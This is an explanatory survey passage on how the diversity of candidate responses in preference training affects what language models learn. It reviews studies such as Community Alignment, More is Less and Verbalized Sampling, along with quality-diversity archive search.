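It makes sense for candidate responses to vary more than the trained model's responses should, because annotators can reject an unwanted kind of response only if they see it. How much more they should vary has to be tested through training and can't be determined from a diversity score.

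### A minimum set of measures

Since each number leaves something out, a study needs several. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is a reasonable model in this respect. It reports embedding distance, overlap in wording, disagreement in what the texts imply and the Vendi score for each task, and it leaves out the third for code, where it makes no sense. For candidate responses in preference training, the evidence above suggests reporting at least the following:

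- The descriptor, with the embedding model or the judge's instructions, and how often it agrees with people on a sample of pairs from the same task.
- The number of responses per prompt and the sampling settings. Scores should come from each prompt separately and only then go into an average, because pooled responses look diverse merely because the prompts differ.
- The number of modes together with an effective number, such as the exponential of the entropy. For the ten monsters, 4 and 2.97 tell us more than either does alone.
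- The share of responses that pass a stated quality threshold, and the number of modes among those that pass.
- One measure that takes degrees of similarity into account, such as the Vendi score, and a separate measure of wording if style matters for the task.
- For a grid, the cells themselves, the QD-score and coverage, with a statement of what fills a cell: any response, a good one or a proven reward-model error.
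- The target, if there is one, with the model's share of each mode set beside the target's.

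## How candidate diversity changes what the model learns

A diversity score is useful only if more diverse candidates lead to a different trained model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind NoveltyBench, tested this in the Community Alignment study, reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, that reply is missing from the comparisons, just as the fungus could be missing in the monster example.

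### What people chose and what the models wrote

To compare the values of people and models, the researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the long-running, international World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and a say in public decisions.

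YouGov, a polling company, recruited 15,000 people for the main survey, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and each person saw 20 of them. Every prompt came with four responses. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On the first dimension, a secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and a person's score was the average over their choices. The second dimension worked the same way.

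In every country the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. The countries hardly differed from one another, perhaps because the prompts had little to do with politics. The 21 open and commercial models tested varied much less. They answered the same prompts in English, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one. Nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, though some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

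According to Zhang and colleagues, the English answers match the preferences of only 41% of people. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. I'm cautious about this figure because their main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. People evidently often liked what the model wrote without special instructions, possibly for reasons unrelated to values. When those choices are included, the scores shift towards self-expression, though many people in each country still lean towards survival values. The survey is still good evidence that people differ, but it gives less support to the claim that the models fail 59% of them.

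### Asking for four answers at once

Preference training depends on what each candidate set contains. When the researchers sampled four responses independently at a temperature of 1, an average of 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, had no consistent effect on the range of values in the responses.

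If every response had the same chance of being traditional, and 15% of sets of four included a traditional response, that chance would be roughly 4%. A set would then need about 23 independently sampled responses to include a traditional one 60% of the time.

The researchers reached 60% with four responses by changing the prompt. They asked the model to write all four together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. A model that writes the four in sequence can take the earlier ones into account, which is impossible with independent sampling.

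For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every answer began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one said the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity.

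### Three sets of candidates, four training methods

The learning experiment used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024 that focuses on conversations about values. The researchers kept the prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and varied where the four or so candidates for each came from:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently.
- The original PRISM responses, which came from 21 different models, also sampled independently.
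- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with negatively correlated sampling.

A GPT-4o judge then simulated an annotator who cares about only one of the four values. It compared the candidates in pairs to choose the one that expressed that value most, and the rest were labeled rejected. The researchers tried four ways of using these labels. The simplest was to put ten chosen responses in the prompt as examples. The second, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both started from the fine-tuned model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge scored each new response by comparing it with a random candidate from the dataset.

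The researchers applied all four methods to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The same judge then compared each trained model with its original version, so a win rate of 50% means that training had no visible effect on the value in question. These are the win rates after DPO, with the smaller model first:

| Value to learn | Llama, independent | 21 models, independent | Llama, negatively correlated |
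|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

The paper summarises the fine-tuning results as a jump from near chance to between 70% and 90%, which is roughly right. Of the 24 models fine-tuned on negatively correlated candidates, sixteen fall in that range, seven fall below it and one falls above. Five of the seven low results concern secular-rational values. Putting examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning. Across both methods, negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the small model prompted with examples for survival values, which scored 43% with negatively correlated examples and 49% with examples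 from 21 models.

Pooling responses from 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than changing the prompt for one model. Self-expression also improved surprisingly much, given that the models already leaned that way. When all four candidates express the same value, the judge has little to choose between, even if that is the value it is selecting for.

### How far to trust the result

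Using one judge for both labelling and evaluation is less of a problem than it seems, because the experiment tests whether a policy can learn that judge's preference from a given set of candidates. All three datasets had the same judge, so its mistakes can't easily explain why only one of them worked well, but they do affect what the models learned. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge scored 86% on traditional against secular-rational values and 78% on survival against self-expression. If it mistook formal language for traditional values, for example, it would also favour a model that had only learned to write formally.

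A more serious concern is that Zhang and colleagues prompted for diverse values and then evaluated the model on values. The prompt didn't name the four values, but it still steered the model toward the right kind of difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same candidates would help a model learn a preference for, say, shorter answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their positive result weaker than their negative one. A useful control would have been to ask Llama for four answers in different tones. If those candidates had also taught the model traditional values, variety in general would explain the result.

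The GRPO comparison is also imperfect because the KL penalty coefficient (β) sometimes differed between conditions. Models trained on independent candidates tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers raised the penalty for them. For the small model and survival values, β was 0.4 with independent candidates and 0.1 with negatively correlated ones. A stronger penalty pulls the win rate towards 50% whatever the data. But negatively correlated candidates still did better where the penalties matched. For traditional values, with β at 0.1 for both, the small model's win rate was 51% with independent Llama candidates and 83% with negatively correlated ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no such penalty, shows the same pattern.

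No human chose between responses in this experiment. The researchers later collected human choices in a public dataset, also called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated responses and one default response. The researchers expect the most meaningful validation of the sampling method to come from future work with this dataset.

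### Why missing responses leave the reward undetermined

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure with uniform candidates mathematically, as a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value, so the reward of a response that never appears in a comparison is not identifiable.

In the monster example, suppose annotators compare only the blind spider, whose true reward is 1.0, and the blind centipede, whose true reward is 1.2. The centipede will win about 55% of the time, and the model can learn the 0.2 difference from that rate. The comparisons don't include the fungus, so a fungus reward of 0 fits the data exactly as well as 2.0.

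This matters because the policy that maximises the training objective depends on every reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference policy writes the spider and the centipede 45% of the time each and the fungus 10% of the time, and β is 1. If the fungus has a reward of 2.0, the best policy writes it 21% of the time. If its reward is 0, the best policy writes it less than 4% of the time. Collecting more comparisons between spiders and centipedes can't show which policy is right, because those comparisons don't measure the fungus's reward.

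Pan and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. The loss for a pair depends on the log-ratios of its two responses, so its derivative with respect to the log-ratio of any other response is zero. A training step therefore gives no push to a good response that is missing from the data. For a response in the data, the direction of the push depends on whether it wins more often than the current policy implies. A response that wins 73% of its comparisons becomes more probable if the policy implies 60%, but less probable if the policy implies 80%, even though annotators usually prefer it.

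The proof assumes that training can adjust each response separately. In a real network, the same parameters produce every response, so training also changes responses that nobody has compared. Preference training would be nearly useless otherwise, because users mostly see responses that were never in the training data. What the model learns in practice therefore depends on which features of responses vary in the data.

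A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features *f*₁ to *f*_m, such as how religious a reply is and how long it is. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\big[f_k(x,y_1) - f_k(x,y_2)\big]$$

If both responses in every pair are equally religious, the bracket for that feature is always zero and its weight *w*_k could be anything. This is true even if the dataset contains both religious and secular replies, as long as they never appear in the same pair.

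The formula also shows that varied candidates can teach a model the wrong preference if their features vary together. Suppose the religious reply in each pair is always longer by the same amount. The data then determine only the combined effect of religion and length. If each feature differs by 1, the formula predicts that the religious reply wins 88% of the time whether the weights are 2 for religion and 0 for length or the reverse. A model trained on such data might learn to write longer replies without learning anything about faith.

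Candidates can also differ in ways that the annotator doesn't care about. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how much preference probabilities vary across all pairs of responses to a prompt. If four replies have equal rewards, every probability is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If two have rewards 2 points higher than the other two, the variance is about 0.10. They prove an upper limit on the size of the DPO training step that shrinks as this variance does. The basic version of this limit uses the policy's own implied preferences, which are all even when DPO starts, so a second version matters more in practice. The second version uses an external reward model and adds terms for that model's errors and its disagreement with the policy. In one experiment with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on the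 tenth of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset.

This measure can miss differences between replies when people disagree about which is better. If half of the annotators strongly prefer the religious reply and half the secular one, a reward model trained on everyone's labels will give both about the same reward. The variance will then be close to zero for the prompts that reveal a difference in values.

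### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues also tested what a preference pair should contain, and their results limit what we can expect from variety alone. They started from the imitation-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five responses from best to worst. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a judge model to compare answers with reference answers and corrects for length.

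The quality of the chosen response affected the win rate much more than the quality of the rejected one. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst of the five, the win rate rose from 25.8% with a low-quality chosen response to 36.5% with the best one. When the chosen response was always the best, replacing the worst rejected response with one nearly as good as the chosen one lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. In a further test with identical chosen responses, a wider quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Simple imitation of the best responses reached 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from a version of DPO that paired them with the model's own current answers.

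An unusual response that always loses is therefore unlikely to teach the model much. A more varied candidate set helps if it contains a better winner. These experiments assume that one reward model can rank all responses on a single scale, which doesn't suit a prompt like the grieving user's, where the best response depends on who is asking.

We can partly separate the two benefits in the Community Alignment results, because supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen responses. For the small model and traditional values, negatively correlated candidates raised the win rate by 20 points with fine-tuning alone and by 32 points with DPO added. For secular-rational values, the gains were 6 and 17 points. Most of the improvement on traditional values, which were rare, thus came from having a traditional response to imitate. Llama already expressed secular-rational values by default, and most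 of the improvement there appeared only when training also used the rejected responses. The comparison is rough because the DPO models also trained for longer.

### When the source gives away the label

Pooling responses from several models is an obvious way to get more variety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety training. They used DPO to train each of six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They kept the prompts the same but created the response pairs in seven different ways.

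They then gave each model harmful requests from a test set called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated 100 responses per model from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the response received a 5. The table shows the average success rate over the six models, so lower is better:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
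| Larger open model | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of a pool of 6 small models | Worst of the pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original dataset, human labels | Original dataset, human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of a pool of 11 models | Worst of the pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of its own | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the two pools and in the last row. For each of the six models, training on its own responses gave the lowest success rate. The result was similar on a second set of safety prompts.

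Wang and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to tell chosen from rejected responses. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the small model every rejected one, a linear classifier separated them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. The small model could apparently satisfy the training objective by moving towards GPT-4o's style, without learning which requests to refuse. In the weighted sum above, safety and source always changed together, so the data couldn't determine the weight of either. When both responses came from the same model, the classifier separated them less accurately and the loss fell slowly. The safest models came from data with moderate separability. Pairs whose responses are almost impossible to tell apart may carry too little information about safety.

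It isn't clear which cues the models picked up. When the researchers repeated the training with human-preferred chosen responses, equalising the average length lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 49%, removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and matching the relevance of the two responses gave 53%. None of these three factors was the main cause, so the surface-cue explanation remains an inference from the classifier and the training loss.

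The title overstates the case against variety. The worst results came from pairs drawn from only two sources, one of which always won. The pool of 11 models did better on average than the pool of six, and slightly better than the original human-labelled data. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 test prompts per model, but the results hardly suggest that each extra source does harm. The researchers also didn't measure how diverse the candidates were.

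The ranking also depends on the safety measure. Models trained on the pool of 11 did at least as well as self-trained models in all six cases when safety was measured with a cruder test that looks for refusal phrases. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, since a response can be harmless without using a standard refusal phrase.

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that data from several models improve performance on general tasks. The researchers repeated the comparison with UltraFeedback prompts and five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For any given model, the average scores of all the methods were within about two percentage points of each other. On this evidence, pooling neither helped nor harmed general abilities, while its effect on safety depended heavily on how the pairs were made.

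### Diverse data first, better data later?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, propose that the value of diversity changes during training. They compared on-policy candidates, which the model being trained generates, with off-policy candidates, which come from other sources. Here the off-policy candidates came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses sampled from 17 models. The same preference model labelled both sets, so only the candidates differed.

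Which candidate responses helped more depended on the model. One round of DPO on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.6% to 34.0% on AlpacaEval 2, while UltraFeedback candidates raised it only to 27.7%. Zephyr-7B, an open model previously trained only by imitation, improved more with UltraFeedback, rising from 8.1% to 20.8%, compared with 13.7% using its own responses. After that, Zephyr gained more from its own responses.

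Sun and colleagues interpret this as two stages. In what they call preference injection, the model doesn't yet know what good responses look like, and diverse candidates help it find out. In preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and needs high-quality candidates to improve further. To separate diversity from the question of who wrote the data, they added candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were less diverse than UltraFeedback but of higher quality, and Zephyr had written neither. The table shows how many points Zephyr gained:

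| Candidates | First round | Second round, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (more diverse) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3 (higher quality) | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | +5.6 | +12.5 |

The reversal fits the hypothesis, but so do other explanations. The two outside datasets differ in both diversity and quality, and no dataset in the comparison was high in both or low in both. A second round on UltraFeedback also repeats the kind of data the model has just trained on, which could reduce the gains regardless of diversity. This part of the study used only Zephyr.

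The researchers also offer a test for which stage a model has reached. It measures how often the preference model favours the model's own responses over the off-policy ones. A model that scores above 50% is considered to be in the later stage and should train on its own responses. Llama-3 scored 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, 23%, and in each case the test correctly predicted which data would work better in the first round. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses, which scored 58% but gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback and only 5.5 from its own responses.

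This test does not measure diversity. It selects whichever candidates the preference model ranks higher, so its success supports a simpler rule about candidate quality at least as well as it supports the two-stage explanation. The experiments do give a good reason not to copy a data recipe from one model to another. Testing whether diversity itself matters early in training would require an experiment that varies diversity while holding quality constant.

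### Separating the preference from its source

Diversity is useful when the candidates in each set vary on the dimension the model should learn, independently of their source and style. Adding models to the pool doesn't guarantee this. The PRISM candidates came from 21 models but still varied too little in values to teach a model those values well. Candidates from GPT-4o and a small model varied a great deal, but their differences in safety were tied to which model wrote them.

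For the grieving user, a developer could use a long and a short religious reply and a long and a short secular one as the four candidates, so that faith and length vary separately. Of the six possible pairs, two differ only in faith, two differ only in length, and two differ in both, with the religious reply longer in one and shorter in the other. An annotator's choices can then show how much each feature matters. If the set instead has two long religious replies from one model and two short secular replies from another, four pairs differ in both features and the other two compare near-duplicates. Adding annotators would not make it possible to separate the effects of faith and length in that set.

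Negatively correlated sampling from a single model solves only part of this problem, because it keeps the source constant but not the style. A model may well write its traditional answers in a more formal tone. A developer can check for this by training a simple classifier to predict the label from length, formatting or tone alone. But the failed controls in *More is Less* suggest that a list of known cues will miss some. A stronger check is to test whether the trained model still prefers the right response when style and values don't match in the usual way, such as when a short, informal reply expresses traditional values.

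## Generating a diverse candidate set

Developers can get candidates that differ in kind by asking one model for four answers with diverse values, as in Community Alignment. Other methods range from changing a single sampling setting to running an evolutionary search for every prompt. Methods that use more compute can produce rarer responses, but a developer may not need them if a simpler method already produces the differences that matter.

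### Higher temperature and more models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability *p*_i, and the temperature *T* reshapes these probabilities before the draw:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. *SimpleStrat*, a proposal for more varied sampling, gives the example of a model that answers "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. If "paper" has the remaining 1%, its share rises to 4% at a temperature of 1.5 and to 9% at 2.

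The temperature also affects every other token in the response. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of spoiling the text. A 200-token response then has an 18% chance of being spoiled. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance per token rises to about 1%, and the chance of a spoiled response rises to 86%. A developer who raises the temperature far enough to get a fungus may therefore well get a garbled response.

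One remedy is to add randomness only to the choice of idea. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes calling the model twice, first to generate a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then to write it out at the default temperature. This doubles the number of calls, and the plans still come from the same model, so if its ideas nearly always involve child spirits, most of the plans will too.

There is little evidence that adjusting temperature alone is enough to produce a diverse candidate set. In the Community Alignment study, temperature had no consistent effect on the range of values expressed in the responses. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* examined book reviews and code, and found that changing the sampling settings or the prompting strategy did not undo the narrowing of model outputs.

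Using several models takes no more calls than sampling one model repeatedly, though the developer has to run or pay for all of them. Wang and colleagues note that UltraFeedback samples responses to each prompt from four of its 17 models. If only one of the 17 tends to write fungi and the draw is random, about three quarters of the candidate sets will leave that model out. Pooling also helps little when the models respond in similar ways, as the 21 models in the Community Alignment comparison largely did. It can also let the policy learn to recognise which model wrote a response and ignore the content.

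### Asking for several answers at once

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, use "enumeration" to mean asking a model for several answers in one reply. They distinguish it from iterative sampling, in which the model writes one answer per call but sees the earlier ones. With enumeration, sixteen answers in lists of four take four calls instead of sixteen.

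*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the list prompt by also asking the model to state a probability for each answer. The prompt asks for five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10, and lower thresholds gave more diverse answers.

The idea is that a trained model gives the most typical reply to any request. When a user asks for a joke about coffee, that reply is a single joke. When the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is a range of jokes, which may resemble the variety in the model's pretraining text. To check this, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with their probabilities. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of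 training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling made the mean embedding distance between responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as direct requests did. People noticed the difference too. For each task, 30 annotators rated 90 pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | Separate requests | List of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
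| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list brought nearly the whole improvement for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with a plain request for all answers and 87% with a request that also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B reached 92% and 94%, respectively. Asking for probabilities therefore seems worth trying for longer creative texts, but it does not reliably improve on a list.

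The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* emphasises diversity gains without a loss of accuracy or safety, but writing quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, and fell more in smaller models. Quality also declined when the researchers asked for too many answers per call, so they mostly used five. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and their quality rose when they reasoned first or received the request over several turns.

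The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems with each method, then fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions to them. The models' average score on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from separate requests, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. This is evidence that the generation method affects what a model learns, but the experiment varied the problems rather than the responses and trained the models by imitation, so preference pairs might behave differently.

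Unlike independent samples, answers from a list are partly off-policy when used for preference training, even though a single model wrote them all. The developer stores each answer with the original prompt, but the model wrote it in reply to a request for several answers. A fungus that appears in most lists may still be very unlikely when a user asks for one monster. Listed answers may also be shorter than ordinary ones. The list prompt in *Gacha Decoding* can state a target length, which would help keep length from revealing how a candidate was generated.

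### Sampling from the base model

A base model often produces kinds of response that later training makes rare. Zhang and colleagues measured this on poems with the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model scored 45.4% on their diversity scale. With direct requests, the model scored 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised the DPO model's score to about 30%, so prompting could still recover about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

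Many base-model responses are unusable. Samuel and colleagues measured a 35% success rate for the base version of Qwen3-4B. At that rate, a developer would need about 46 samples to get 16 usable responses. Having a trained model rewrite the base model's drafts would waste fewer of them, but it adds a model call for each one.

### Quality-diversity search with a judge model

Independent sampling draws each response without regard to the kinds the developer already has, whereas quality-diversity search keeps an archive of responses and tries to fill the gaps in it. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adapted MAP-Elites to text by using language models both to write new candidates and to judge them.

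One task was to write short stories about a spy and a politician. The archive sorted the stories by genre, from romance to horror, or by ending, from happy to tragic, or by both. The search started with three handwritten stories that spanned this range, and a language model imitated them to produce the first entries.

For each new story, the algorithm picks stories from the archive and lists them in a prompt, each under a line such as "Here is a random example of". The model continues the pattern with another story. This is called language model crossover because the new text tends to combine features of the examples. It replaces the random mutation of ordinary evolutionary algorithms and needs no special training.

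The algorithm then prompts a judge model with two kinds of question about the story. For quality, the question is whether this is a good story about a spy and a politician, and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gives a score between 0 and 1. For the story's position in the archive, the question is, for example, whether it is romance or horror, and the probabilities of those answers are compared in the same way. The genre axis has 20 cells, which are narrower towards the ends because small changes in probability there correspond to larger changes in the text. The usual MAP-Elites rule then determines whether the story enters the archive.

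The researchers ran this loop for 2,000 iterations on the stories and on opinion pieces about eating vegetables, which they sorted by how positive they were. They compared it with four simpler methods:

- Repeating the same prompt with the three handwritten examples.
- Shuffling the order of those examples.
- Adding every new text to a growing pool and drawing the examples from there.
- Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring texts in that pool.

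Over five runs per task, the archive search had significantly higher QD-scores than all four other methods. With both story axes, which gave 100 cells, it scored about 84 out of a possible 100. Keeping only the highest-scoring texts did no better overall than repeating the original prompt, so optimising for quality alone did not produce new kinds of story.

### What human readers made of it

The advantage was much smaller when people judged the texts. The study covered five texts from each run, with two blinded annotators per text, who were co-authors or colleagues. They rated quality from 1 to 5 and sorted the texts into three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. The human QD-score adds up the average quality in each category and scales the total so that the maximum is 1:

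| Method | Opinions | Story genre | Story ending | Average | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same examples each time | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Growing pool | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| Highest-scoring pool | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Archive search | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 3.9 |

On average, the archive search and the unchanged prompt did equally well. With only 15 texts per method, the differences between tasks could easily be due to chance. The study was also a poor test of coverage, because the researchers deliberately picked texts from different parts of each archive and any method could fill just three categories. The study does show that the judge's labels made sense to people. The judge agreed with an individual annotator on the category 73% of the time, as often as two annotators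 agreed with each other.

Bradley and colleagues also replaced the judge with embeddings. They scored the quality of an opinion piece by its similarity to a short description of the task, and set its position by whether it was closer to "This is a positive opinion" or to the opposite. Averaged over four versions of the search, the human QD-score was 0.63 with the judge and 0.37 with embeddings, and the quality rating was 3.2 and 1.9 respectively. The embedding search produced texts that nearly repeated the task description. This is a strong argument against using similarity to a description as a quality score. It is weaker evidence against using embeddings as a behaviour descriptor, because the researchers replaced both measures at once.

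### Poems in a grid of 25 cells

Another experiment used GPT-4 to write and judge poems. The grid combined five forms (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) with five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). The model rewrote one poem from the archive in a different form and tone, instead of imitating several examples. The judge identified the closest form and tone and rated quality from 1 to 10, so a perfect archive of 25 poems would have a QD-score of 250.

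After 200 iterations, the archive search scored 130, compared with 99 for 200 rewrites of the same starting poem and 76 for 200 independent poems. The search still left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

The researchers then added the desired form and tone to the rewriting prompt. This guided search did about as well as a method with no archive, which asked GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen form and tone. With an older version of GPT-4, the guided search outperformed that method. If a developer can name the kinds of response in advance and the model can write them on request, evolutionary search may add little. It helps more when requests for a kind of response often fail, because it can start from an archived response that is close to the desired kind.

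### Using the archive as the prompt

Language model crossover shows the model a few texts but not how good they are or which cells they occupy. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, add both to the prompt. Each archived solution becomes one line listing its fitness, its features and then the solution itself. The last line lists only a fitness and features, and the model writes the solution.

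The monster archive from earlier shows how this would work for text. It contains a blind centipede (fitness 1.2), a dripping-water centipede (0.7) and a fungus with miners' voices (2.0), and it has an empty cell for monsters that aren't animals and attack by force. The prompt lists the three monsters by their distance from that cell, farthest first. The dripping-water centipede leads the list because both its body and its method of attack differ from the cell's, while the other two monsters each differ in only one. The final line asks for a monster that isn't an animal, attacks by force and has a fitness of 2.4, which is 20% above the best so far. A model that continues the pattern might write the living rockslide.

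Lim and colleagues tested the method on solutions made of 5 to 24 numbers rather than text. The tasks were two standard mathematical functions, a simulated robot arm and a six-legged robot. In most cases the method did better than MAP-Elites with ordinary mutation, especially at finding high-fitness solutions. The result is encouraging, but a sequence of integers has a much simpler pattern than a set of stories, and a judge's score for a story is noisier than the value of a function.

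### How an archive can mislead

Any response can enter an empty cell, so a full archive may contain a lot of poor text. *Diverse Prompts* (2025), which used MAP-Elites to evolve prompts for language models, reports high coverage on one logical deduction task when all prompts are counted, but only 20% for prompts that scored above 55%. This wasn't typical, as good prompts covered more than 60% of the grid in 21 of 28 runs, compared with 6 runs for random search. A minimum quality for entry would keep out poor text, but the search would lose some weak responses that might have led to better ones.

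The search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Bradley and colleagues found that human ratings rose with the judge's scores up to about 0.995, but were unrelated to them above that level. MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text it finds in each cell, so over 2,000 attempts it selects for text the judge overrates as well as for good writing. The handwritten starting examples seem to have limited this. Without them, the judge's QD-scores were comparable, but the average human score was 0.38 instead of 0.77.

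A human annotator could still reject such texts when comparing candidates. But if the judge that filled the archive also provides the preference labels, its mistakes go straight into the training data.

A grid can also leave out an important feature of the text. When the researchers sorted the spy stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. No axis measured that interaction, so the archive could look complete despite the gap. Someone has to notice such a gap before developers can add an axis for it, although a language model could propose further axes. In the story task, adding a second axis halfway through the search brought the QD-score close to that of a search that had used both from the start.

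### Training on an archive

Only a few experiments have trained a language model on the texts that archive search produces. Bradley and colleagues fine-tuned their story-writing model on the best texts in the archive while the search was running. Doing this once made little difference. Doing it repeatedly lowered the QD-score from 84 to 79 or less, probably because the model overfit to examples the search had already found.

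*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) comes closer to how a deployed model is trained. The task was to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. For each of 1,000 questions, a base model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight queries and then eight rounds of eight variations. A second model classified the working queries by approach, such as joining two tables or nesting one query inside another, and the search prompted for approaches still missing. A program checked every query by running it, so no judge had to rate its quality.

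The 72,000 candidates filled 2,708 cells with correct queries, or 2.7 per question. The first 8,000 filled 14 cells per 100 candidates, while the last 32,000 added fewer than 2 per 100. Two correct queries for the same question used different strategies 66% of the time if they came from the searched archive, compared with 46% for a separate set of 72,000 independent samples.

They then trained the model with GRPO and had it imitate archived queries at each step. On the main benchmark, the trained model averaged 9.1 distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts per question, compared with 7.4 using the independently sampled archive and 3.0 using GRPO alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly practising varied correct answers, and the search added less. With either archive, the model answered about 75% of questions correctly at least once.

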